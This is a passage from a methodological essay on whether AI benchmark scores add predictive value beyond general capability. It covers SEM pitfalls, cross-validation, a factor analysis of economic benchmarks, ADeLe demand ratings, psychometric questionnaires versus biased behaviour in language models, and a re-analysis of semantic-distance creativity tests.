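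But a benchmark usually has more questions than the team has models, and standard SEM software can't handle that. *Covariance-Based Structural Equation Modeling in Small-Sample Settings with p>n* (2026) explains that the usual fitting method has to invert the table of variances and covariances, which is impossible here because the table is singular. The team could group the questions into a few subtotals or, as in *AI Cartography*, analyse many small random sets of them.

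Item-level models also assume that no other habit links the answers, but this assumption did not hold for the questions in *AI Cartography*. If a habit linked answers to the planning questions with answers to the index questions, it would bias the increment in the same way as a shared grader.

#### Putting a prior on reliability

A Bayesian analyst can replace a single assumed reliability with a prior, a distribution of plausible values. Suppose the team considers all values from 0.70 to 0.95 equally likely for the index's reliability. Since 40% of that range is below the break-even value of 0.80, the team should assign a 40% probability to planning having a negative effect, even before allowing for sampling error.

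With one score per ability, the observed correlations can rule out reliabilities that imply impossible results, but they can't distinguish among the rest. Testing more models would hardly change this. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior, and the team should justify that prior with evidence about the index, such as how strongly its component benchmarks correlate.

The prior must also allow the two abilities to be correlated. The correction works because a model with a high planning score is probably more capable than one would estimate from its index score alone. Independent priors for planning and general capability leave out that information, so the false increment can remain even if the analyst specifies the amount of measurement error correctly.

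#### Impossible estimates

Structural equation models (SEMs) sometimes produce a negative error variance (a Heywood case) or a correlation above 1 between two abilities. *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) lists possible causes of Heywood cases, including small samples, outliers, missing data, too many factors and a wrong model. Dropping the score with the negative error variance often moves the problem to another score.

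According to *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression*, failures like these are likely to be more common when there are few cases and the factors are strongly correlated. AI evaluators often face both conditions. SEM can also fail to produce a usable answer. In the small-sample simulations of *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, a study of support within families, SEM failed to converge properly 7.4% of the time.

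The alternative in that study is to first estimate a score for each ability, then use the scores in a regression. One version gave unbiased coefficients and was more precise than SEM in small samples. But its confidence intervals missed the true value too often, partly because the regression treated the estimated scores as exact. Bootstrapping both steps together improved the intervals for nonzero effects.

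If the planning team gets an impossible estimate, it should report the estimate and the assumptions that produced it. The cause might be a shared error or a wrong factor model, and changing the assumed reliability until the software returns a sensible number would hide that problem.

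## Testing the claim on held-out scores and outside outcomes

A score that improves a regression's predictions for the models it was fitted to might not improve them for new models. The planning team can check this by holding out some models, fitting the regression to the rest and predicting the held-out models' success on long tasks.

### Predicting models the regression has not seen

In five-fold cross-validation, the team divides its 100 models into five groups. It fits the regression to four groups, predicts long-task success for the fifth, and repeats this until it has predicted every model once. It does this with the index alone and again with the planning test added, then compares the mean squared errors:

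gain = error with the index alone − error with the planning test added

If long-task success has a variance of 1, a gain of 0.01 means the planning test predicts an additional 1% of that variance.

The gain is usually smaller than the rise in R², because each extra weight is estimated with error. If the scores are normally distributed, the planning test's expected gain with 100 independent models is about 0.016, compared with a rise in R² of 0.022. With 30 models, the expected gain is slightly below zero. The planning scores would still contain the same information about long-task success, but 30 models are too few to estimate the weight well enough to benefit from it.

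Many prediction methods also have settings to choose. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large weights, and the analyst has to decide how heavily. If she tries seven penalties and reports the lowest held-out error, that error is partly luck. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using a second cross-validation within each training set of models to choose the penalty, then measuring error on models that played no part in the choice.

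The same rule applies to anything else the analyst estimates from the data. If she uses factor scores as predictors, she should estimate the loadings from the training models only and apply the resulting weights to the hidden models. She should also leave the outcome out of the factor analysis, or the predictors will contain part of what they are supposed to predict. Related models should stay in the same group.

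Cross-validation protects against overfitting but not against residual confounding, so with enough models the planning test would pass a held-out test every time.

### Deciding the analysis in advance

An analyst who tries many versions of a held-out test can still pick the one that gives the answer she wants. She can choose the baseline, the prediction method, the number of factors and the rule for excluding models. If she writes down these choices and the result that would count as success before seeing the scores, readers can tell whether she predicted the result or explained it afterwards.

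Zhu's study of economic benchmarks shows how hard this is to do completely. He saved his analysis plan 59 minutes before he captured the leaderboard data. He deposited it publicly only later, so the evidence for the timing is his own computer's file record, which he acknowledges is weaker than a registry's timestamp. The leaderboard was also already public, so the timing can't show that the plan was independent of the scores.

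The plan fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds but not the prediction method, and whether the fourth hypothesis held depended on the method. Zhu set the threshold for the release-date adjustment at 15 points because he had misread a similar result in Kearns's thesis. His result narrowly missed this threshold, which he kept after finding the error.

### Do economic benchmarks form their own factor?

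Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that general capability scores miss. He used a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same software. He tested his hypotheses on the 96 of 421 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic. GDPval rates models using pairwise comparisons of their work on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line tasks, τ³-Banking tests multi-step banking work, and τ²-Bench tests tool use in conversations with a simulated user. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

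| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and less of any other factor | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form a separate factor | All four load at least 0.40 on a retained factor, and more than on any other | Only one factor retained | No |
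| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with ridge regression |

The second and third rows are two parts of one hypothesis. The 74.5% comes from a three-factor model, since a single factor would by definition account for all the shared variance.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. The method compares each eigenvalue with those from random data of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random ones. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first factor. Adjusting the scores for release date also left one factor.

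This is weak evidence that no economic factor exists, for the same reason as in Krakauer's analysis. In the unadjusted data, the eleven eigenvalues after the first added up to only 2.47, and the second would have needed to be nearly two-thirds of that total to pass. Zhu describes the sample as small for this test.

When he extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. He treats this as exploratory, partly because no rule had selected three factors. The label "economic" is also doubtful, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loaded on this factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

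### The held-out gain

For the prediction test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. He used nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds, and estimated the factors again from each set of training models. These are the average results for the four economic benchmarks, using the best prediction method for each set of predictors:

| Predictors | Share of held-out variance explained |
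|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 45.9% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
| First of the three factors alone | 11.0% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80.0% |

The average of the other benchmarks was already a strong predictor, and three factors improved on it by 3.7 points. The gain was almost the same, at 3.8 points, with only one configuration of each base model.

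| Benchmark predicted | Gain from three factors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four economic benchmarks | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |
| The other eight benchmarks | 0.048 | Not calculated |

The pooled interval is about as narrow as it would be if a model's errors on the four benchmarks were unrelated. But the errors may well be related, because they all come from the same 96 configurations. If they were perfectly correlated, the four separate intervals would imply a pooled interval of about 0.002 to 0.072, which would still barely exclude zero.

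The choice of baseline matters far more than this. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance, so against that baseline the gain would have been about 0.7. Zhu calculated the factor scores so that each one holds roughly what is left of a factor after removing the other two. If the factors are as strongly correlated as they were in his date-adjusted data, this removes most of the general capability from each score. The 11% therefore doesn't show that general capability predicts economic scores badly. The average of the benchmarks keeps general capability, so it is a much fairer baseline.

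The form of the scores may also explain why the result reversed with some prediction methods. Two linear methods, ridge regression and elastic net, gave gains of 0.037 and 0.036. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, gave losses of 0.23 and 0.18, and they did worse with three factors on all four benchmarks. A linear method can recover general capability by adding the three scores, but a tree splits the models on one score at a time. It therefore needs many splits to approximate a sum, and 96 models are too few to support many splits.

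The random forests also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the average alone, so the linear result is more believable. But the plan hadn't specified a linear method, and an analyst who had used only random forests would have reported the opposite.

### Why several factors can beat one index

If three factors predict economic benchmarks better than a simple average does, those benchmarks might depend on separate abilities, or the three factors together might just measure general capability better. An average weights noisy and precise benchmarks equally, while a regression on three factors can adjust the weights.

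If one general ability produced all the correlations between Zhu's benchmarks, measuring it better could raise the share of variance explained in economic scores by about 0.019, which is half the gain he found and at the bottom of its interval. The average rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.79, so by the Spearman–Brown formula, that ability would account for about 97.6% of the variance in an average of eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in economic scores, so a perfect measure of the ability would explain about 77.1/0.976, or 79.0%.

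The rest of the gain probably has some other source, especially since the gain rose to 0.058 with four factors and 0.059 with five. That source could be a separate ability, but a factor could also help by capturing a shared task format or a tool that some models handle badly. When Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1, the predictors still included Terminal-Bench Hard, a closely related set of tasks that he had classified as scientific coding. When he predicted τ³-Banking, they included τ²-Bench, from the same family of tests.

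Another possible source is the shape of the score distributions. On a very hard benchmark, most models score near zero and only the best models' scores differ much. Several hard benchmarks will share this curve, and because factor analysis assumes straight-line relations, the curve may show up as a separate ability. Zhu calls his third factor "physics and hard reasoning". The three benchmarks with the highest loadings on it, CritPt (research physics), Humanity's Last Exam and τ³-Banking, are the same three he lists as most strongly bunched near the floor, in the same order. τ³-Banking also had the largest gain of the four economic benchmarks.

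Replacing scores with ranks raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 94.5%, and straightening the curves instead raised it to 91.8%. Both results suggest much of what the other factors captured was curvature. Repeating the prediction test on the ranks would show how much of the gain remained.

The other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain, which makes a specifically economic ability even less likely. Zhu concludes that the twelve benchmarks, including the economic ones, contain predictive structure that a single index misses. He also says that showing whether an economic benchmark adds information the others lack would require hiding all four economic benchmarks together or using an outside outcome, and he did neither.

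The planning team can add more general indices before the planning test to find out whether the test measures a separate ability or only helps measure general ability more accurately. In the invented example, the planning test adds 2.2 percentage points after one index. If the team first adds a second index, equally reliable and with independent errors, the test's contribution drops to 0.7 points, and after five such indices it is about 0.1. If planning ability had an effect of its own, the contribution would level off above zero. The team needs indices built from different benchmarks, because five versions of one index would share the same errors.

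### Zhu's two-test protocol

Zhu proposes that benchmark builders run both of his tests on any new benchmark. In the structural test, the builder adjusts all the benchmarks for release date and checks whether the new one separates from the general factor. In the predictive test, the builder hides the new benchmark's scores and checks whether several factors predict them better than the average of the other benchmarks does. In his view, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares structure with the other benchmarks beyond general capability, and one that fails both measures only the general progress of models over time.

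The protocol is easy to run because it needs only scores and release dates that leaderboards already publish. But it tests whether other scores improve the prediction of planning. The planning team's question about incremental validity is the reverse, since the team wants to know whether planning scores improve the prediction of something else.

A near-copy of an existing benchmark could do very well on the protocol, because the two might form their own factor, which would predict the copy better than a general average would. A benchmark that measured a completely new ability could fail the predictive test because nothing else in the collection would predict it. Zhu recognises this second problem and says that such a benchmark needs an external outcome. The protocol is better suited to finding structure in a set of benchmarks than to showing that any one of them adds information.

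### Rating what each question demands

Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between models, so it can't find an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis partly for this reason and partly because the mix of models changes every few months. The same limit applies to incremental validity. If all the models in a sample plan equally well, planning scores can't explain why some succeed more often than others, even if the tasks require planning.

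The team's alternative, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), defines the abilities first. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026). They wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to more than 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating each demand from 0 to 5 or more. The levels are roughly logarithmic. At level 3, for example, a sample of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

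Zhou and colleagues measure a model's logical reasoning ability using only the questions where no other demand is higher than the demand for logical reasoning. They calculate the share the model answers correctly at each level of that demand, from 1 to 5, then fit a falling S-shaped curve. The area under the curve is the ability score. If the model gets nearly all the easiest questions right, the score is about the level at which it succeeds half the time. They assume the curve reaches zero at level 20, so the score of a model that still does well at level 5 depends partly on that assumption.

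This procedure needs only one model's answers, so the score doesn't change when other models are added to the sample. It also lets evaluators check what a benchmark requires. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. SciBench had the highest overlap, with only 40% of the abilities on either list appearing on both, and nine benchmarks had no overlap. A planning team could rate its own questions in this way before testing any models.

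### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate random forest for each of 15 models, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o, it was 0.882 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.851 on unfamiliar tasks. These are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

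| Ratings used | AUC on new questions | AUC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 |
| 11 broader categories | 0.825 | 0.797 |
| Six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| All except atypicality, unguessability and volume | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Only atypicality, unguessability and volume | 0.742 | 0.701 |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in training data, and volume is how long the task would take a person. Most benchmarks aren't designed to measure atypicality, volume or unguessability, yet these predict a good deal on their own. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that many benchmarks partly measure things their builders didn't intend.

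The comparisons with other methods mostly favour ADeLe. Its predicted probabilities matched actual success rates more closely than those of two less interpretable methods, one using word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and the other a LLaMA language model. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands, without training a forecaster. At the best setting they tried for each set of rubrics, the formula's average AUC was 0.757 with ADeLe's demands, 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and 0.672 or less with a taxonomy of everyday uses of AI.

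None of these results shows that a single ability adds predictive information about which models will succeed. Each random forest predicts one model's answers, and that model's planning ability is the same for every question, while the amount of planning required varies. Rating how much planning each question requires could therefore be very useful for predicting which questions GPT-4o will fail, even if planning scores added nothing to a forecast of whether GPT-4o will outperform another model.

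Zhou and colleagues estimated the importance of each rating by shuffling its values among the questions and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Every rating had some importance, and the most important was how much a question requires knowing what one does and doesn't know. Removing a rating and retraining the random forest could give a different result, because the new forest could use related ratings to make up for the loss. The ten most important ratings also differed between the three groups of models.

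The extra ratings seemed to help little on new benchmarks. The version with six ratings had an average AUC of 0.742, and one with 11 broader categories had 0.745. A single forest trained on all 15 models, with all 19 ratings and each model's name, had 0.735. In the experiments that added the most important ratings first, accuracy on unfamiliar material stopped improving after about eight ratings. Zhou and colleagues suggest overfitting as one reason, and think different benchmarks may need different ratings.

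To test whether an ability adds predictive value, someone could calculate ADeLe profiles for a large sample of models, predict an outcome from general capability alone, and then check whether adding that ability improves the prediction. Fifteen models from three groups would be far too few.

### When the outcome is behaviour

In both studies discussed so far, the outcomes are themselves benchmark scores or answers. Zhu cites work by Wan and colleagues that comes a little closer to the workplace. They built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared how well these and generic benchmarks correlated with GDPval across ten models. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks correlated with GDPval at least as well as the generic ones. But GDPval is still a benchmark, and comparing two correlations doesn't show what one test adds to the other.

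Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared test scores with behaviour in more realistic tasks. They gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They then asked the models to do things that users might ask for:

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | Differences in stereotypically male and female words |
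| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to a US city | Whether white users get better-off areas |
| Moral values | Give advice on everyday dilemmas | Whether the advice supports a given value, as judged by GPT-4o |

The questionnaire scores were related to each other as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, and two other expected relations also appeared. The tests would have seemed valid if Jung and colleagues had stopped there.

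Across the 16 models that could do the tasks, questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour, and the correlations were weak or negative for all three constructs. On racism, larger models within a family tended to score better on the questionnaire but show more bias in their housing advice.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaires partly measure whether a model detects a sensitive question. That would also make their scores correlate, because they all elicit opinions in the same format. A different kind of outcome does not share this format, so it can reveal a problem that correlations between tests hide.

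The sample is too small to show how weak the relations are. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5. These models are probably not independent, since five are from the Qwen series and four are versions of Gemma. The encouraging correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism is also uncertain, since its interval just reaches zero.

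Noise in the measures could also hide a real relation. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items when the order of the options was reversed. The word counts in the reference letters are also crude. The list of stereotypically male words includes "do", and the search matches only the start of each word, so it would also count "document". Random noise like this can weaken a correlation but can't explain a strong negative one.

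The study has no control measure, so it tests predictive validity rather than incremental validity. A questionnaire with no overall correlation could still add information once general capability is known. For example, larger models might give safer answers but show more bias in tasks, while among equally capable models, those with less safe answers show more bias. These two patterns could cancel out in the overall correlation. Testing this would require many more models and a reliable capability index.

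The planning team could combine an outside outcome with the held-out test. It might give each model the same random sample of real maintenance requests from a software company. Engineers would decide whether to accept each result without knowing which model produced it. Before seeing any results, the team would record its indices, its prediction method and the smallest gain worth having. It would then leave out one developer's models at a time and predict their acceptance rates with and without the planning scores. A gain would show that the scores help predict useful work, though the team would still need the additional indices to argue that planning ability was the reason.

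## A claim checked from start to finish: creativity tests for language models

Researchers often give language models short word tests that psychologists designed for people, and report the scores as evidence of how creative the models are. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four such tests predict creative work beyond what general capability predicts. This is a question of incremental validity, and the paper includes enough figures for readers to check the answer.

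Even in people, the evidence for these tests is modest. Scores on one of them, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), correlate 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on another creativity test, in which people list unusual uses for everyday objects. Scores on the unusual-uses test correlate only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements.

### Four tests and seven outcomes

The DAT asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. An embedding model turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists, and the score is

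DAT = 100 × average over all pairs of words of (1 − cosine similarity)

The Conditional DAT sets the same task, but every noun must also relate to a cue word. It gives separate scores for difference and relevance, plus an overall score. In the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), a model writes chains of 20 words, each suggested by the one before, and scores well if the chain keeps moving away from its earlier words. Questions on the Remote Associates Test (RAT) have right answers. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

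Schapiro and colleagues collected the available scores for 55 models from ten developers on seven benchmarks of creative work. Their control measure was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam.

| Outcome | What models do | What determines the score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Answer users' writing requests | Users' votes between two answers | 0.87 |
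| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Write from 32 difficult prompts | Claude Sonnet's judgements | 0.77 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | Write short stories with required elements | Several language models' ratings | 0.47 |
| Hivemind | Answer open questions repeatedly | Embedding distance between the answers | −0.59 |
| NoveltyBench | Answer open questions repeatedly | How distinct and how good the answers are | −0.32 |
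| Kombine | Combine unrelated things into new concepts | Embeddings and language models' ratings | 0.61 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Propose a research idea from one keyword | Language models' ratings | 0.18 (in an earlier version of the study) |

Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure output diversity. Their correlations with MMLU-Pro are negative because more capable models tend to repeat themselves more.

### The published results

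Schapiro and colleagues report a raw correlation for each test and outcome, which they call validity, and a correlation after controlling for MMLU-Pro, which they call specificity. The DAT did best on creative writing:

| Outcome | Raw correlation with the DAT | Controlled for MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The RAT also correlated with creative writing, but its correlations stopped being significant once the analysis controlled for MMLU-Pro. No test significantly predicted output diversity, and none predicted every kind of creative work well.

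Some conclusions changed between versions of the study. An earlier version, which controlled for two capability measures, reported that the Conditional DAT best predicted output diversity and introduced a new test that seemed to predict scientific ideas. The conference abstract of *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* instead reports that none of the tests predicts scientific ideas well and calls for new tests.

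### What "specificity" measures

Specificity is a semi-partial correlation, but not the one whose square gives the rise in R². Schapiro and colleagues remove MMLU-Pro from the outcome and leave the test whole. Write v for the correlation between test and outcome, a for the correlation between test and control, and R for the correlation between outcome and control. Then

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

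rise in R² = specificity² × (1 − R²) / (1 − a²)

For Arena, the squared specificity is 0.39² = 0.15, so the DAT explains about 15% of the variance in creative writing ratings that MMLU-Pro leaves unexplained. That unexplained variance is 24% of the total. The published correlations imply that a is about 0.34, so the rise in R² is about 0.04, not 0.15. For EQ-Bench, the squared specificity is 0.28 and the rise in R² is about 0.16.

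Specificity can also exceed the raw correlation, as it does for Mazur. If a test is unrelated to the control, removing the control from the outcome takes away variance that the test could not predict, so the test correlates more strongly with what remains.

### A ceiling on specificity

Schapiro and colleagues prove a limit on how specific a test can be, given its raw correlation with an outcome. With v and R fixed and R positive, specificity is highest when a is as low as possible. But a cannot take just any value, because a test and a control that both correlate strongly with one outcome must also correlate with each other. Three correlations are possible together only if

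1 + 2vaR − a² − v² − R² ≥ 0

since otherwise some weighted sum of the three variables would have a negative variance. Rearranging gives

(a − vR)² ≤ (1 − v²)(1 − R²)

so the lowest possible a is vR − √[(1 − v²)(1 − R²)]. Substituting this into the formula for specificity gives the bound:

specificity ≤ v√(1 − R²) + R√(1 − v²)

If R is negative, the second term uses its absolute value. The published bound applies to the absolute value of specificity but keeps the sign of v, so it can fail for tests with negative raw correlations. Using the absolute value of v fixes this.

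For Arena, R is 0.87, and √(1 − 0.87²) is 0.49. A test that predicted Arena ratings perfectly would have v = 1 and a specificity of 0.49. Its specificity could not be higher, because MMLU-Pro already explains most of the variance in Arena ratings.

The DAT's 0.39 is well below its limit, which is about 1.00 for a test with the DAT's raw correlation of 0.49. The limit of 0.49 given above applies to a test with a raw correlation of 1. To reach 1.00, a test would have to measure exactly the part of Arena ratings that MMLU-Pro misses. A test that balanced the two criteria could in principle correlate at about 0.86 with both the full Arena ratings and that part.

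The conference abstract cites the gap between existing tests and these limits as a sign of meaningful room for better tests. There may be such room, but the bound is weak evidence for it because it shows only which correlations are arithmetically compatible. In addition, part of the variance that MMLU-Pro leaves unexplained is noise in the ratings, which no test can predict.

### How good a control is MMLU-Pro?

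If MMLU-Pro measures general capability imperfectly, some of the DAT's specificity could be general capability that the control missed. The break-even reliability, aR/v, shows how imperfect the control would have to be to explain the whole increment. Rearranging the specificity formula gives

a = [v − specificity × √(1 − R²)] / R

For Arena, a is (0.49 − 0.39 × 0.493)/0.87, or 0.34, and the break-even reliability is 0.61. For EQ-Bench, a is 0.55 and the break-even reliability is 0.56. For Mazur, a is only 0.02.

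It would be odd for the DAT's correlation with MMLU-Pro to vary this much. The likely reason is that the figures come from different sets of models. A model without an MMLU-Pro score can count towards the raw correlation but not the controlled one, and each outcome covers different models anyway. Fortunately, Schapiro and colleagues publish scores for each model, so readers can calculate a directly from the models that have all three scores:

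| Outcome | a, inferred | Break-even, inferred | a, calculated directly | Break-even, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.39 (39 models) | 0.70 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 (27 models) | 0.67 |
| Mazur | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 (18 models) | 0.22 |

The direct figures are more trustworthy because each row uses one set of models, although they rely on one embedding model, GloVe, while the main results average over three. Among the 18 Mazur models, the DAT's correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.55 after controlling for MMLU-Pro. The published rise from 0.61 to 0.68 therefore seems to come from comparing different models, so it is not evidence of a real increase.

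On these figures, the DAT's increment would remain despite noise in the control if general capability explains more than about 70% of the variance in MMLU-Pro. In the factor analysis of 156 models described earlier, one factor explained an average of 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and at least 58% in each, so the figure for MMLU-Pro could plausibly be above or below 70%.

MMLU-Pro scores and Arena ratings correlate at 0.87. If they have only general capability in common, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of general capability's share of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores. That share must then be at least 0.87², or 0.76, which is above every break-even value in the table. With about 40 models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation allows a share as low as 0.59, and the minimum would be lower still if voters reward academic knowledge for its own sake. Even so,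 the correlation makes noise in MMLU-Pro an unlikely explanation for the whole increment.

Noise in MMLU-Pro could still explain much of the gain in R² from adding the DAT. If general capability accounted for 80% of the variance in MMLU-Pro, that gain would shrink from 16 points to about 9 on EQ-Bench and from 4 to about 2 on Arena, based on the published figures.

### General qualities that an exam misses

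Even a precise multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning can't measure everything that makes one model generally better than another, and it stops separating the best models once they all do well. GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.4 score 0.87 and 0.88 on MMLU-Pro, but 1301 and 2019 on EQ-Bench. With MMLU-Pro as the control, the two look almost equally capable, so another test could seem to explain the EQ-Bench gap just because newer models do better on it. GPT-5.4 also has the highest DAT score of all the models. Adding release date as a control would show how much of the increment is due to newer models doing better.

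In the earlier version of the study, Schapiro and colleagues controlled for a second measure, the overall Arena rating, which comes from users' votes on requests of all kinds:

| Outcome | Raw correlation with the DAT | Controlled for MMLU-Pro and overall Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Mazur | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The Arena link almost disappears. In one way this control is too strict, because the overall and creative writing ratings come from the same platform and correlate at 0.98, so controlling for one removes nearly all the variation in the other. But that correlation also means that Arena's creative writing rating is hardly distinguishable from general popularity. If the DAT adds to MMLU-Pro in predicting that rating, it would add about as much in predicting how users rate models overall, so the Arena result doesn't support a claim about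 creativity.

EQ-Bench and Mazur correlate with the overall rating at 0.83 and 0.79, so they differ from it enough for a fair test. The DAT's correlations with both remained significant after controlling for the overall rating. This is the best evidence that the DAT adds something, but it depends somewhat on the embedding model. For EQ-Bench, the controlled correlation was 0.42 and significant with one embedding model, but 0.28 and 0.29 with the other two, neither significant.

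### Related models, many comparisons and AI graders

Sixteen of the 55 models come from OpenAI, including three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. NVIDIA's only entry is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the original is also in the sample. If the 39 Arena models came in families of four, and the product of the two intraclass correlations were 0.3, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size to about 21 independent models, and the Arena increment would no longer be significant.

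Six test scores and seven outcomes make 42 pairs, so about two should be significant at the 5% level even if no test predicts anything. A Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.0012. The published figures imply that the DAT has partial correlations of about 0.42 with Arena, 0.63 with EQ-Bench and 0.68 with Mazur. With 39, 27 and 18 independent models, the p-values would be roughly 0.01, 0.0005 and 0.003, so only EQ-Bench would pass. The correction is conservative here because the outcomes overlap, and the DAT's positive links with all three writing benchmarks count as some evidence for the test. But the benchmarks share many models, so they are not three independent confirmations.

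The new test in the earlier version asked for ten nouns that were very different from one another but related to a set of scientific terms. Adding it to the DAT and RAT raised R² for scientific ideas from 0.011 to 0.293 (p = 0.040), but a result from only 17 models can easily mislead. Schapiro and colleagues had also tried other numbers of terms, another vocabulary and other scoring rules, and the settings they reported had the highest or nearly the highest correlations. With everyday vocabulary, the test's raw correlation with scientific ideas was 0.24 instead of 0.57. If the researchers chose the settings after seeing such results, the p-value is too low. The later version does not include this test in its findings.

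AI grading is a smaller problem here than for many benchmarks. An embedding model scores the DAT, so the test and the writing outcomes don't share a grader whose mistakes could inflate both. But Claude Sonnet grades EQ-Bench, and some of the models with the highest scores also come from its maker, Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 1991 and 1965 on EQ-Bench, close behind GPT-5.4, and about 89 and 90 on the DAT, where language models average 81. If Claude Sonnet gives higher scores to writing like its own, that could explain part of the link between DAT and EQ-Bench scores. Repeating the analysis without Anthropic's models would be a quick check.

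Schapiro and colleagues used an old snapshot of the Mazur leaderboard because later snapshots, which used new judges, covered at most ten of their models. Nobody can yet tell whether the DAT's link to Mazur scores would hold with different judges. The DAT adds the least predictive value on Arena, the only writing benchmark with human judges.

### The Remote Associates Test and output diversity

The finding that the RAT predicts nothing beyond general capability holds up well. In the earlier version, controlling for general capability reduced the RAT's correlation with Arena from 0.76 to −0.02, with EQ-Bench from 0.57 to −0.04, and with Mazur from 0.50 to 0.07. A noisy measure of general capability would normally make the RAT seem to add something, so these near-zero correlations strengthen the finding.

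That doesn't prove the RAT measures only general capability. It had only 30 questions, and several models got 28 or 29 right, so it could hardly separate the best ones. Memorisation may also affect the scores. *CREATE* (2026), which introduces a harder test of association, points out that models have often seen standard creativity test questions in their training data. A model that has memorised more of the internet would then do better on both the RAT and MMLU-Pro.

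The finding on output diversity is much less secure, because a non-significant result means little in samples this small. In the earlier version, the Hivemind comparison had up to 21 models, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.58 with 80% probability. On NoveltyBench, the Conditional DAT correlated at 0.63, which was not significant. Schapiro and colleagues first called the Conditional DAT the best predictor of output diversity and later concluded that no test predicts it. The samples are too small to support either conclusion with much confidence.

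They have better evidence for the idea behind the later conclusion, that a model can produce very different words within one answer and still give much the same answer every time. GPT-5.4 included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 DAT responses, which directly shows that a high DAT score doesn't guarantee variety across responses, at least for that model.

### What would show that the DAT measures creativity

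A correlation between DAT scores and good writing could still have little to do with creative ability. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that repeatedly picks the word furthest from those already chosen. It scored 94.1, well above the averages for people (78.4) and language models (81.1), although it can't write a story. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) makes a similar comparison with two baselines, one that picks words at random and one designed to score highly. A language model might do well on the DAT by inferring what the scoring rewards, and the same skill could help it satisfy an AI grader's rubric.

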